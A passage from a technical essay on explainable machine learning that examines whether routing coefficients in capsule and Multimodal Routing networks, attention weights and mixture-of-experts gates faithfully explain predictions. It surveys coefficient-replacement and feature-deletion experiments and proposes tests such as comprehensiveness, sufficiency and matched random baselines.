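| B | Text | (0, 0.74) | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| B | Audio | (2, 0.5) | 0.91 | 0.45 |

Networks A and B both output a logit of 0.91. In each, the text and audio features contribute equally, and deleting either one roughly halves the logit. But text has a much larger coefficient than audio in network A, and a much smaller one in network B. The ordinary routing loop computed these coefficients from the votes, without any tampering.

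This example covers only one clip, and a rival network would have to produce the same outputs with different coefficients across a dataset. Wiegreffe and Pinter's procedure could test whether that is possible by training a second routing network to match the first one's outputs while pushing its coefficients away from the first one's. It would be sensible to start with their less demanding check, which is to retrain the network from several random starting points. If the coefficients for the same clip already differ widely between those runs, there's no need to train a rival.

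### The length and sign of what a weight multiplies

An attention weight also does not measure the vector it multiplies. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) studied BERT, an early transformer language model with 144 attention heads, each computing its own weights. BERT gives very large weights to the separator, a marker between passages that carries little meaning. They multiplied each weight by the length of its vector after the head had transformed it. The separator's importance then largely disappeared, because large weights on it tend to go with short vectors (a rank correlation of −0.69).

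In BERT, more frequent words also tend to have shorter vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75 between frequency rank and length), but their attention weights are almost unrelated to frequency (0.06). Kobayashi and colleagues also used attention in a German-to-English translation model to work out which German word each English word came from. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8 per cent with attention weights alone and 25.0 per cent with weighted lengths.

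A routing network can also give a large coefficient to a vote that is close to zero and so hardly matters, but only in the unusual case where the feature's votes for all the other labels point away from those labels' concepts. If all of the feature's votes are close to zero, its coefficients are split evenly among the labels.

The network also has less need to do this. An attention head's weights must add up to 1 over the words, so the head has to put its weight somewhere even when no word contains useful information. A routing network can lower the feature's activation instead. In the sentiment task, Tsai and colleagues report average activations of about 0.99 for the text and the voice and 0.68 for the text-and-face feature. The network therefore lowers the activation of some features, but on average it doesn't reduce any of them to zero.

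Multiplying each coefficient by the length of its vote can still produce a misleading chart. In the earlier example, the text vote for "positive" has length 2 and the audio vote has length 1.41. The products are 1.85 for text and 1.16 for audio, which puts text further ahead than the coefficients alone do, even though audio supplied nine tenths of the logit. This happens because length includes the parts of a vote that are orthogonal to the readout vector, which don't affect the logit.

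The missing sign is the more serious problem. Liu and colleagues tested for it with a polarity test, in which they removed the top-weighted input and checked whether the model became less confident. If an explanation has signed weights and the top input's weight is negative, the model should instead become more confident. They averaged the results of three ways of removing an input: cutting it out, masking its attention and replacing it with a blank.

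Multiplying attention weights by vector lengths did about as badly on the polarity test as using raw attention. In one restaurant review that the model classified as negative, both methods gave positive weights to "good service" as well as "horrible garbage". More worryingly, other common measures of faithfulness gave nearly the same scores to explanations that passed the test and those that failed it. A team that used only those measures could rate an explanation highly even though its top item counted against the prediction.

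This objection applies fully to routing coefficients, which also have no sign, but the test needs an adjustment. In the worked example with both labels, the text feature passes when the other coefficients are allowed to change, because deleting it lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.83 to 0.79. The feature fails if the other coefficients stay fixed, because deleting it then raises the probability to 0.85. For routing, it is best to run the test both ways and report both failure rates.

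### Attention as an explanation in 2025 and 2026

Recent work mostly uses raw attention as a baseline for better methods. *DEX-AR* (2026), which explains the output of models that take both images and text, includes raw attention as a "naive" control because it ignores how the weights affect the prediction. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) finds that methods combining attention with gradients generally perform better than attention alone. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) concludes that raw weights are insufficient evidence of causal importance and favours experiments that alter the attention heads.

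Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) show in *Learning to Attribute with Attention* that attention weights contain useful information about which earlier words or sentences a language model relied on when it wrote a statement. They measured reliance by deleting sources, since removing an influential one should make the statement less probable. Simply averaging the attention weights over all heads predicted reliance well for some models and poorly for others, such as Phi-3.5-mini.

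In one example, Phi-3.5-mini was asked to find the shortest field goal in a report on an American football game. One attention head put most of its weight on the three field-goal distances, while others put theirs on unrelated words. Averaged over all heads, the weight was highest on a seemingly arbitrary word.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore learned how much to rely on each attention head. For each of 2,000 examples, they deleted 32 random sets of words, then fitted one number per head so that the weighted sum of attention would predict the effects of the deletions. On new examples, this method predicted deletion effects about as well as methods that need many deletions for every example, and better than a gradient baseline. So attention can be a good guide to what a model used, but in this case it took 64,000 runs of the model to learn how much to rely on each head.

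The same approach could calibrate routing coefficients against deletion effects, but this would have little benefit because measuring the effects directly takes only seven runs of Multimodal Routing's small routing layer.

*Learning to Explain* (2026) objects to deletion as the standard because of the unfamiliar inputs and the compensation already discussed, and because there is no ground truth for checking the results. Its own method learns from attention patterns to predict which words people would highlight as reasons. The objections are fair, but training on human reasons makes an explanation more plausible in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense without showing what the model relied on. A model that relied on a film's title would still get an explanation that pointed to the smile.

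Researchers have not agreed on a test to replace deletion. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that faithfulness tests rest on different assumptions, that their conclusions can vary across tasks and models, and that validating the tests remains an open problem. A single good score is therefore weak evidence that routing coefficients explain a prediction, especially if the score comes from another task.

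### Competition among the labels

All these studies tested a different mechanism, so their findings may not apply to routing. In the text classifiers, each word has one attention weight, whichever label the model chooses. A routing network gives each feature a separate coefficient for every label, and a larger coefficient for one label leaves less for the others. If "good service" and "horrible garbage" were separate features, the network could send one to "positive" and the other to "negative", while attention could only give both high weights.

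This advantage can partly make up for the missing sign if a feature usually supports the label that gets most of its weight. The worked example does not meet that condition, because the text feature sends most of its weight to "positive" but adds more to the logit of "negative".

It's easy to measure how often this happens in a trained model by comparing, for every feature in every clip, the label with the largest coefficient and the label that receives the largest contribution. If the two match in 95 per cent of cases, the coefficients are a useful summary of where each feature's support goes, but if they match in half, the competition between labels doesn't justify reading the coefficients that way.

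The outcome of the competition should also depend on the clip, but Tsai and colleagues' averages already made it doubtful that it does. The average of about 0.82 from the text-and-voice feature to "most positive" is possible only if the coefficient is above 0.5 in at least 63 per cent of the sampled clips. Unless most of those speakers were extremely enthusiastic, "most positive" received most of this feature's weight in many clips where it was the wrong label. Anyone defending the coefficients as explanations would have to show that the remaining variation follows what the speakers said and how they said it.

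### The additive logit

Routing's other apparent advantage is that the logit is an exact sum with one term per feature. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025), a review of explanation methods for multimodal models, describes a similar design, the Concept Transformer, in which the probability of each class depends on the input through attention scores. The model's designers explicitly aimed for faithfulness.

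However, the classifiers that Jain and Wallace criticised have the same property. Their attention layer produces a weighted sum of word vectors h_t, and the model takes its product with a learned vector θ before the final function:

score = θ · Σ_t α_t h_t = Σ_t α_t (θ · h_t)

Here α_t is the attention weight of word t. The sum has the same form as the logit in Multimodal Routing, with one exact contribution per word vector. Serrano and Smith's classifiers also apply a linear layer directly after the final attention layer. Attention did badly in both studies even though the scores were plain sums, so an additive logit isn't enough to make the coefficients trustworthy.

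Routing does have an advantage over large transformers, where many more layers process the output of each attention step. Explaining a BERT prediction requires combining weights from 144 heads in 12 layers, whereas Multimodal Routing has a single routing layer.

Jain and Wallace's BiLSTM and simple models both had additive scores, but attention agreed much better with the other measures when the encoder kept the words apart. This also suggests that routing coefficients are most likely to be informative in the closest equivalent, a network whose features each come from a different part of the input. Multimodal Routing differs from such a network because it uses combined features.

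## Replacing the coefficients to see whether the output changes

Anyone with a trained routing model can test whether a prediction depends on its coefficients by replacing those in the last round with equal weights, random weights or averages over a dataset. The votes, activations and readout vectors stay the same, and the logits are recomputed from the same sum.

In the worked example with text and audio, the model chose "positive" with a probability of 0.83, and the coefficients for "positive" were 0.92 for text and 0.82 for audio. If we set every coefficient to 0.5, the logit for "positive" falls from 1.90 to 1.15, the logit for "negative" rises from 0.30 to 2.00, and the model chooses "negative". So this prediction depended on the coefficients, but not in the way a chart of them suggests. The text feature would add 4 to the logit for "negative" with a coefficient of 1, so its coefficient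 of 0.92 for "positive" mattered mainly because it left only 0.08 for "negative".

Replacing a clip's coefficients with averages across clips is a narrower test, which shows whether the values specific to that clip matter. Suppose that in the average clip the text feature sends 0.90 of its weight to "positive" and the audio feature sends 0.80. The clip keeps its label when these averages replace its own coefficients, with a probability of 0.81. The coefficients still matter, but a fixed table of weights would have given nearly the same result. If both averages were 0.60, the label would change to "negative", and the values specific to this clip would be part of the reason for the prediction.

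### Training a new network without routing

Several studies have replaced routing with fixed coefficients before training, rather than after it, and compared the resulting network's accuracy with that of a network that routes normally. This shows whether the task requires routing, but not whether an existing network relies on its coefficients, because the new network learns different votes.

Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Improving the Robustness of Capsule Networks to Image Affine Transformations*, trained capsule networks with every coefficient fixed at the same constant. On all four image datasets they tested, these networks did slightly better than networks with routing. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they classified 76.3 per cent of images correctly, compared with 74.6 per cent with routing. A third version, which learned its coefficients in training and used the same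 ones for every image, scored 76.4 per cent.

The result also weakens some of the best early evidence for routing. Sabour and colleagues had found that three rounds of routing worked better than one on images of overlapping digits, but Gu and Tresp's network without routing recognised 95.5 per cent of such images, compared with 95 per cent for the one with routing.

Their explanation is that the learned matrix can absorb a coefficient:

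r_ij (f_i W_ij) = f_i (r_ij W_ij) = f_i W′_ij

Training can directly find a single matrix W′_ij that makes a separate coefficient unnecessary, but only if the coefficient is the same for every image. Whether it is the same is the point in dispute, so the accuracy figures are better evidence than the algebra.

Later results are consistent with those figures. Gu, Tresp and Hu (2021), in *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network*, changed one component of a capsule network at a time. They trained on ordinary handwritten digits and tested on rotated, stretched or shifted ones. Accuracy was 93.6 per cent without routing and 90.1 per cent with it. *RobCaps* (2023) also concludes that routing does not help against such changes, or against images altered to fool the network.

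### Five routing algorithms

In *Capsule Networks Need an Improved Routing Algorithm*, Paik, Kwak and Kim (2019) ran both kinds of test. They put a single capsule layer on top of a deep image network, so the routing led straight to the classes, as it does in Multimodal Routing. They compared the original algorithm by Sabour and colleagues, called CapsNet here, with four variants that measure agreement or update the weights differently.

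The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs. The two CIFAR-10 columns compare separately trained networks. SmallNORB is a set of grey-scale pictures of objects from many angles. Its columns show what happened when networks trained with routing were given equal weights at test time.

| Algorithm | CIFAR-10: trained with equal weights | CIFAR-10: trained with three rounds | SmallNORB: three rounds throughout | SmallNORB: three rounds in training, equal weights in testing |
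|---|---|---|---|---|
| CapsNet | 90.86 | 88.41 | 91.11 | 91.39 |
| OptimCaps | 93.39 | 93.16 | 90.90 | 90.94 |
| GroupCaps | 91.36 | 91.51 | 90.14 | 89.96 |
| EMCaps | 93.03 | 92.56 | 91.17 | 91.61 |
| AttnCaps | 93.20 | 70.27 | 84.01 | 84.10 |

On CIFAR-10, only GroupCaps did better with three rounds of routing than with equal weights, and its gain was smaller than the spread between runs. On SmallNORB, the table shows that overwriting the trained networks' coefficients changed the performance of all five by less than the spread between runs, although Paik and colleagues write that overwriting "rather improved" it.

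AttnCaps shows why the two tests need separating. On SmallNORB it reached 90.7 per cent when trained with equal weights but only 84.0 per cent when trained with routing. Giving the routing-trained network equal weights at test time left it at 84.1 per cent. Routing had harmed the network during training, when it learned worse votes, and the coefficients themselves hardly mattered at test time.

Paik and colleagues also tried random weights, redrawn every round. Networks trained this way did about as well as those with equal weights. But the weights lay between 0.8 and 1.2, so no feature could get more than one and a half times the weight of another. This is closer to equal weights with some noise than to shuffled coefficients, so we can learn little from it about what would happen if a coefficient of 0.9 became 0.1.

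Accuracy is also an unreliable measure of whether outputs changed, because it doesn't record which images were misclassified. CapsNet made errors on 8.9 per cent of the SmallNORB images with its own coefficients and on 8.6 per cent with equal ones. Hardly any predictions changed if these were largely the same images, but up to 17.5 per cent did if they were entirely different. Explaining single predictions requires knowing which is the case, and so comparing the outputs image by image.

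One of their experiments comes closer to this. They trained CapsNet briefly on handwritten digits and then guessed each image's class twice, first as the class with the largest total of votes before routing had changed any weight, and then as the class that received the most weight after routing. Both guesses were right for 95.75 per cent of the images and both were wrong for 2.50 per cent, so only one was right for the remaining 1.75 per cent.

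So the features mostly sent their weight to the class that was already ahead. This is a real difficulty for the charts, because a high coefficient for the predicted label may then be a consequence of the label's lead and not a cause of it. The same could happen in Multimodal Routing. A concept that is already long gives a higher score to any vote pointing its way, and so attracts more weight in the next round. (There the readout vectors also affect the label, so the longest concept doesn't always win.)

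### More rounds, more extreme coefficients

When Paik and colleagues ran ten rounds of routing, most coefficients fell to 0 and a few rose to 1. They explain this with the update rule. If a_ij is the agreement between feature i's vote and concept j, each round changes the coefficient as follows:

new r_ij = r_ij exp(a_ij) / Σ_k r_ik exp(a_ik)

A concept with better agreement therefore gains weight, which pulls it closer to the vote and improves the agreement again. The coefficients can stop changing only if all of a feature's weight goes to one concept, or if the feature agrees exactly equally with every concept that still has any weight. The second case is very unlikely. *The Convergence of Dynamic Routing between Capsules* (2025) proves that the procedure converges, and by the argument above, it normally settles on a single concept for each feature.

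The nose from the first section had a coefficient for "face" of 0.73 in the second round and 0.88 in the third. With the same fixed agreements, the coefficient would reach 0.9999 in the tenth. It rises because the designer chose more rounds, even though the nose fits the face no better. The extra certainty didn't improve CapsNet's answers on CIFAR-10, where accuracy fell from 88.9 per cent with two rounds to 86.5 per cent with ten.

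Multimodal Routing computes its scores afresh in each round and does not add them up, so its coefficients need not go all the way to 0 or 1. They still depend on the number of rounds. For the example with three features and the labels "happy" and "sad", further rounds give these coefficients for "happy":

| Feature | Two rounds | Three rounds | Many rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text and face | 0.98 | 0.999 | 1.00 |
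| Voice | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Text | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

After two rounds, the chart appears to show that "happy" got more of the voice than of the text. After a third round, the difference practically disappears. Building an explanation on a gap of this size would be unwise, at least without checking that it survives one more round.

Not every trained network has extreme coefficients. *Capsule Networks Do Not Need to Model Everything* finds that ordinary training leaves them spread widely over the destinations. The difference probably comes from the size of the agreements. If a feature's agreement with one of ten classes is higher by 1 than its agreement with each of the others in every round, its coefficient for that class is 0.45 in the third round. If the gap is only 0.01, the coefficient is 0.102, barely above the 0.1 of an even split.

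### How much the routing varies from image to image

If the coefficients are nearly the same for every input, replacing them with averages can't change much. Mitterreiter and colleagues, who found no parse tree in their 121 network designs, measured this variation directly. For each capsule, they took the standard deviation of its coefficient to each destination over all images. They divided this by the standard deviation under "perfect" routing, in which the capsule always gives all its weight to one destination and chooses each of the n destinations equally often:

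perfect standard deviation = √((1/n)(1 − 1/n))

The average over the destinations is 0 if the coefficients never change and 1 if the routing is perfect. Multiplying it by n gives what the paper calls the expected number of target capsules. The name is a little misleading, because a capsule that always uses the same destination gets 0 and one that switches evenly between two of ten destinations gets 3.3. The number is better treated as an index of variation.

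For a network with four routing layers, trained on handwritten digits, they report the following averages over ten training runs.

| Routing layer | Active destinations | Variation (0 to 1) | Variation × destinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 14.9 | 0.30 | 4.50 |
| Second | 7.0 | 0.25 | 1.72 |
| Third | 5.9 | 0.30 | 1.79 |
| Last (to the ten digits) | 10 | 0.38 | 3.78 |

Each middle layer had 16 capsules, but many had died in training, meaning that they output almost nothing for any image. The low figures of 1.72 and 1.79 are therefore out of about seven and six destinations, not 16. Mitterreiter and colleagues single out the last layer as having more variable routing. By the last column, its routing varies about twice as much as the previous layer's, but the proportional measures are closer, at 0.38 and 0.30. Most of the apparent contrast arises because all ten digit capsules stay active.

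The coefficients in the last layer don't always vary much, either. Their best CIFAR-10 network with a single routing layer, which feeds the classes directly, had a variation of only 0.06. For ten classes the perfect standard deviation is 0.3, so a typical coefficient in that network varied by about 0.02 from one photograph to the next. A chart of these coefficients would look almost the same for a ship and a frog.

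Mitterreiter and colleagues also retrained their networks with equal weights. On the altered digits, equal weights did better than routing in all 21 of the best designs, by three to eight percentage points. On CIFAR-10, the figures in their appendix show routing doing better in 19 of the 21 best designs and tying in the other two, although the main text says equal weights did better there too. Some of the deeper networks failed almost completely with equal weights.

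So routing can help accuracy even though the coefficients hardly vary. These two findings are compatible because each network also learned a starting score for every connection. A coefficient can be far from an even split and still be the same for every image, in which case it is useful in the same way as any other learned parameter.

### One set of coefficients for every image

In *Fast Inference in Capsule Networks Using Accumulated Routing Coefficients*, Zhao, Kleinhans and colleagues (2019) replaced the coefficients of trained networks with one "master" set prepared in advance. They did this to skip the routing loops, which are slow.

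They ran a trained network on all its training images and saved the coefficients from the last round. They averaged these coefficients separately for each class and rescaled them. From the averages for images of the digit 0 they kept only the coefficients leading to 0, from the averages for 1 only those leading to 1, and so on. The network then used the resulting table for every new image. Each column of the table shows how the features typically connect to a class when that class is the right answer, so the table isn't quite a plain average over the dataset.

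They did this for networks that turn scores into coefficients with a softmax, and for networks that instead use max-min scaling, which sets each feature's largest coefficient to a fixed upper value and its smallest to a fixed lower value. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | Max-min: own coefficients | Max-min: master set | Softmax: own coefficients | Softmax: master set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
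| Digits | 99.55 | 99.43 | 99.28 | 98.92 |
| Digits with busy backgrounds | 93.09 | 92.93 | 89.08 | 84.34 |
| Clothing | 92.07 | 91.52 | 90.52 | 80.16 |
| Rotated digits | 95.42 | 95.04 | 93.72 | 84.13 |
| CIFAR-10 | 75.92 | 70.33 | 73.65 | 47.11 |

With max-min scaling, the master set did almost as well as the network's own coefficients on the four simpler datasets. The network could use the same weights for every image and still tell a 3 from an 8, since their votes differ. For those images, the distinguishing information was in the votes, which the chart omits, so it's hard to say what is local about an explanation that consists of the weights. On CIFAR-10 the master set did 5.6 points worse, so the image's own coefficients made some difference there.

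Zhao and colleagues chose the method because coefficients for images of the same class resemble one another, a pattern they call a "unique signature" for the class. This similarity helps with speed, but it makes the coefficients less useful for explaining individual predictions. If the chart for the smiling woman looks like the chart for any other "happy" clip, a reader learns little from it beyond the label.

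The losses with softmax are much larger, but a defect in the master set keeps them from being strong evidence that coefficients specific to each image matter. Zhao and colleagues applied a second softmax to the averages, which flattens them. If a feature's average coefficient is 0.19 for one class and 0.09 for each of the other nine, the second softmax turns the 0.19 into 0.109. The softmax columns therefore show what happens when a trained network gets nearly equal weights.

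Accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls from 73.7 to 47.1 per cent, although most of the network's own coefficients were already close to 0.1. With about a thousand capsules, many tiny differences in the same direction can evidently decide between two classes. The narrow range of the coefficients in *CapsFake*, the detector for edited images, therefore does not prove that they are unimportant. Overwriting all of them with one constant would test their contribution much better than a histogram does.

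This result conflicts with that of Paik and colleagues, whose networks were little affected by equal weights. However, they ran their replacement test only on SmallNORB and with a much deeper network in front of the routing layer. Perhaps their features already separated the classes so well that any reasonable weights would have worked.

The collapse contrasts with the retraining results of Gu and Tresp, whose capsule networks performed no worse on CIFAR-10 when trained with constant coefficients from the beginning. The task doesn't need routing, but a network that has learned to use routing can fail without it. Retraining studies therefore don't prove that a trained model ignores its coefficients.

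### Gates in language models

The 2026 versions of these tests concern mixture-of-experts language models. As in the malware detector, a gate selects a few experts and weights their outputs, but here it does so for each token (a word or part of a word). A test can replace either the hard selection of experts or the soft weights.

*Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) replaces the coefficients in a trained model that uses eight experts at a time. It measures the effect on perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. Keeping the chosen experts but discarding the gate's weights raised perplexity by 49.7 per cent. Drawing the experts at random according to the gate's probabilities, instead of taking the top eight, raised it by 310 per cent, and choosing them without using the gate raised it by 1,667 per cent.

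These effects are large, so the capsule results don't extend to routing in general. The effects also suggest that the list of experts a gate selected is a better guide to what the output depended on than their exact weights. Multimodal Routing provides no such list, because every concept receives some of every feature.

In *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept four models frozen and tried alternative sets of experts, of the same size, on individual tokens. On tokens that a model predicts with confidence, the gate's preferences matched how useful the alternatives were. On the uncertain tokens that matter most in hard reasoning, the preferences were uninformative, and the gate missed better alternatives. They attribute this to training, which evaluates only the route the model takes. An average over all tokens would have hidden the difference. If routing coefficients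 behave in the same way, they'll be least informative for the borderline clips that people most want explained.

The effect is again smaller when the model is retrained. In *Self-Routing* (2026), random routing did substantially worse than a learned gate, but a rule with no learned parameters of its own did about as well as the gate. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) states in its subtitle that routing topology "does not determine language modeling quality". Models trained with different routes can evidently be equally good, but that is no reason to think that a given model would work as well with another model's routes.

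### Applying the test to Multimodal Routing

In fairness to Multimodal Routing, its only routing layer connects directly to the labels, unlike the middle layers of a deep capsule network, and a second round of routing raised its accuracy. Hooman and colleagues' clinical model also performed worse without its coefficients.

The first part of this defence answers the findings on middle layers, but not those from Paik and colleagues or the nearly static CIFAR-10 network, which both concern routing directly to classes. The gain from the second round was measured by comparing separately trained models, but as AttnCaps showed, routing can change what a network learns without its coefficients mattering at test time.

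A better argument is that Multimodal Routing has only seven features, so each coefficient affects the output more than it would if there were a thousand. On average, the text-and-voice feature sends about 0.82 of its weight to "most positive". Equal weights would cut this to 0.14, reducing the feature's contribution to that label to less than a fifth of its original size. It would be surprising if this left the model's predictions unchanged.

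Replacing the coefficients with their averages is the more interesting test. If nearly all predictions stay the same, the model works like a linear model with fixed weights on its features, and only the activations vary between clips. The contributions would still explain individual predictions, but the coefficients would provide no additional information about the individual clip.

Another reply is that a weight can describe a computation correctly even if a different weight would have given the same answer. Suppose a school counts the final exam for 60 per cent of a grade, and a pupil scores 80 in the exam and 80 in everything else. The pupil would get 80 under any weighting, but the school still used 60 per cent. This is a sound defence of the weak claim but not of the strong one, because the 60 per cent weighting isn't the reason the pupil got 80.

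When a replacement does change the output, the result is harder to interpret. The coefficients may have mattered, or the network may have reacted badly to a combination of votes and weights that its own loop would never produce, as critics of the attention experiments objected. An unchanged output is clearer evidence than a changed one. It therefore helps to start with replacements that stay close to what the network normally computes:

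1. Use the coefficients from another clip with the same predicted label. If the output changes, they carry more information than the label does.
2. Use the averages over the dataset. If the output changes, the values specific to this clip matter.
3. Use equal weights, which means 1/7 for the sentiment task and 1/6 for the six emotions. If the output changes, the model needs unequal weights of some kind.

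The replacement coefficients have to go into the last update of the concepts, because the next round of routing would overwrite them if they went in earlier. Hooman and colleagues' coefficients add up to 1 over the ten routes, so equal weights would each be 1/10.

For each replacement, researchers should report how many clips' predicted labels changed and how far the probability of the original label moved. If swapping coefficients between any two "happy" clips affects neither prediction, the model may still be accurate, but the chart for one clip would explain the other clip's prediction equally well.

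## Removing the features that the coefficients rank highest

Replacing the coefficients shows whether their values affect a prediction, but people reading a chart usually want to know whether the prediction needed the features with the tallest bars. A deletion test checks this by removing features in the chart's order and rerunning the model, as Serrano and Smith did with attention weights.

For Multimodal Routing, the test could run as follows:

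1. Rank the seven features by their coefficients for the predicted label.
2. Set the top feature's activation to 0, run the routing again from the start and record the new probability of that label.
3. Do the same with the top two features removed, then the top three, and so on.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the features ranked by contribution.
5. Compare both rankings with the removal of equally many features chosen at random.

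The random comparison is essential because removing almost anything tends to lower a model's confidence. Seven features form only 21 pairs and 35 triples, so one can test them all instead of sampling. The top-ranked pair is the most important one if removing it lowers the probability more than removing any other pair, but if it comes eleventh of 21, the ranking did no better than chance. A random ranking would put a clip's most important feature first one time in seven, so a general claim about the coefficients needs many clips.

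The random groups should also resemble the deleted group in other respects. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) matches its random deletions by number. *How to Loop MoE* (2026) also matches them by how heavily the model uses them. To test whether a language model can do without the experts that its gates rarely choose, it compared the damage from removing those experts with the damage from removing each of 20 random groups of other experts that handled the same share of the traffic. In all 16 comparisons, the damage from removing the rarely chosen experts was within or above the range for the random groups. The equivalent for routing is to match features by activation, since removing a feature that the network has already reduced to 0.05 can hardly change anything.

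### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Two scores summarise the results. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) define them in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of language models. If m(x) is the model's probability for its predicted label on the full input x, and r is the set of features that the explanation selects, then:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

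A high comprehensiveness score is good because it means the prediction depended on the selected features. For sufficiency, a low score is better, since it means the selected features are almost enough by themselves. Both scores can be negative if removing features makes the model more confident.

In the worked example with text and audio, the model chose "positive" with a probability of 0.83. The text feature had the larger coefficient, and the audio feature made the larger contribution. Selecting one feature by each method gives these scores:

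| Ranking | Feature selected | Probability without it | Comprehensiveness | Probability with it alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | Text | 0.79 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Contribution | Audio | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.04 |
| Random (average) | Either | 0.57 | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.26 |

Ranking features by coefficient is worse than ranking them at random on both scores. The two scores mirror each other here only because removing one of two features is the same as keeping the other. With seven features the scores can diverge, so both are worth reporting.

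The scores also depend on how many features one selects. DeYoung and colleagues therefore averaged over several cut-offs, from the top 1 to the top 50 per cent of words. They compared attention weights with the explanation method LIME and with random scores. The table gives comprehensiveness for four tasks.

| Task | Attention | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.129 | 0.187 | 0.058 |
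| Checking claims against a text | 0.037 | 0.212 | 0.034 |
| Questions about a passage | 0.036 | 0.213 | 0.029 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.105 | 0.437 | 0.081 |

Attention clearly beat random removal only on film reviews. On the last task, a score of 0.105 might look like a modest success without the random column. Attention's sufficiency on that task was 0.583, against 0.487 for random words, so the words with the most attention preserved the prediction less well than randomly chosen words. These results are for attention in models from 2019, but they show that a deletion score means little without a random baseline.

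### Unfamiliar inputs

Deleting features gives the model incomplete inputs that may never have occurred in training. In Tsai and colleagues' network, for example, the text feature is almost always close to fully active, so the network has had little training without it.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) explain why this matters in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They accept that if confidence falls when features are removed, that fall is a fact about the trained model. But they object that a model's response to inputs unlike its training data depends heavily on its random starting weights and on settings such as the strength of regularisation, whereas people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data.

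The clearest example is a model that classifies single words as positive or negative. To measure a word's importance, one replaces it with a mask symbol and subtracts the new probability from the old one. Every score then depends on the model's output for the mask symbol, which the model has learned nothing about.

They solve this by training the model on incomplete inputs as well. Each training batch includes a second copy of every text with 50 to 95 per cent of its words removed. This lowered accuracy on complete texts by an average of 0.7 points and raised it on incomplete ones by up to 22.9 points. It also changed the deletion scores considerably. For yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, the comprehensiveness of the best explanations fell from 72.8 to 47.8 points. Much of the original score apparently came from the ordinary model's sensitivity to gaps in the text.

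Designers could prepare a routing model in the same way by setting random activations to 0 during training. Retraining a model after the deletion, as a test called ROAR does, also addresses the problem of unfamiliar inputs. But *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) points out that the result then describes a different model from the one in use. Hase and colleagues' method avoids this problem only if the model in use is the one that was trained on incomplete inputs.

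For a model already in use, one can replace a feature with the same feature from other clips and average the results. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) finds that, for images, replacements that keep the input more familiar to the model also remove less information. Realistic replacements can also add misleading evidence. When Hase and colleagues used a language model to fill the gaps in a text, accuracy was often more than 10 points lower than with the best simple method of removal.

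*Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) avoids deletion tests, partly because a model's designer can manipulate them. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) demonstrates this with a procedure that detects incomplete inputs and treats them differently. On one task, the procedure raised the comprehensiveness of attention from 0.13 to 0.61 and that of random scores from 0.05 to 0.65, while the model's F1 score on complete inputs stayed at 58.2.

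Rejecting deletion entirely seems too strict for a routing layer with seven features, where one can easily set a feature to zero, replace it with its average, and swap in the same feature from a hundred other clips. The resulting order of the features is worth relying on only if all three methods agree on it, in which case the choice of method hardly matters.

### Redundant features and re-routing

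Suppose two features carry the same information, and each adds 3 to the lead of "positive" over "negative". With no other features, the lead is 6 and the probability of "positive" is 0.998. Removing either feature lowers the probability only to 0.95, so each has a comprehensiveness of about 0.05. Removing both lowers it to 0.50. An explanation that includes only one of them would look unfaithful, although that feature contributed half the lead.

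The logits are more informative here than the probability. If the coefficients stay fixed, removing either feature halves the lead, which shows that the feature mattered. Features that share an input should also be removed together. In Multimodal Routing, the transcript feeds four of the seven features, so a test of whether the prediction depended on the words has to remove all four. The remaining three features represent the voice, the face and their combination.

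It also helps to remove the least influential features first, as *F-Fidelity* (2024) describes, to see whether the remaining ones are enough. If removing the five lowest-ranked features leaves the label unchanged, the top two were sufficient, even if others could have replaced them.

Re-routing complicates both versions of the test, because removing one feature changes the weights of the rest. *Segregate, Refine, Integrate* (2026) measured this in a sentiment model with gates on its audio and visual streams. When the video was missing, the visual gates closed and the audio gates opened further, although they were not explicitly trained to do so. A small fall in accuracy after removing the video may therefore mean that the model compensated by relying more on the audio. Running each deletion with both fixed and recomputed coefficients, as in the polarity test, separates the effect of losing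 the feature from the effect of re-routing.

If the coefficients sum to 1 across the features, removing a feature unavoidably causes some re-routing. For example, removing a feature with a coefficient of 0.4 and rescaling the other coefficients multiplies each of them by 1/0.6, or about 1.67. The test then measures the combined effect of losing one feature and greatly boosting all the others.

In *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?*, Javadov (2026) applied this kind of deletion to a small language model in which each step uses softmax weights to set how much it draws on the results of earlier steps. Javadov removed one group of these sources at a time and rescaled the remaining weights. The table shows the results for one of the model's two types of step. The right-hand column gives the fall in the log-probability of the correct answer, where a fall of 1 means the answer became about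 2.7 times less likely.

| Source | Average weight | Fall in log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| Current state | 0.603 | 1.25 |
| Original word vectors | 0.228 | 6.38 |
| Most recent completed block | 0.085 | 0.06 |
| Older blocks | 0.083 | −0.19 |

Removing the source with the largest weight did only a fifth as much damage as removing the source with the second-largest weight (1.25 against 6.38). The experiment used one model and 200 artificial look-up questions, of which the model answered only 54 per cent correctly, so the exact numbers may not generalise. Javadov also warns that a source with no measurable effect may carry information that other sources can replace. But the gap is large, and the network had learned these weights in training.

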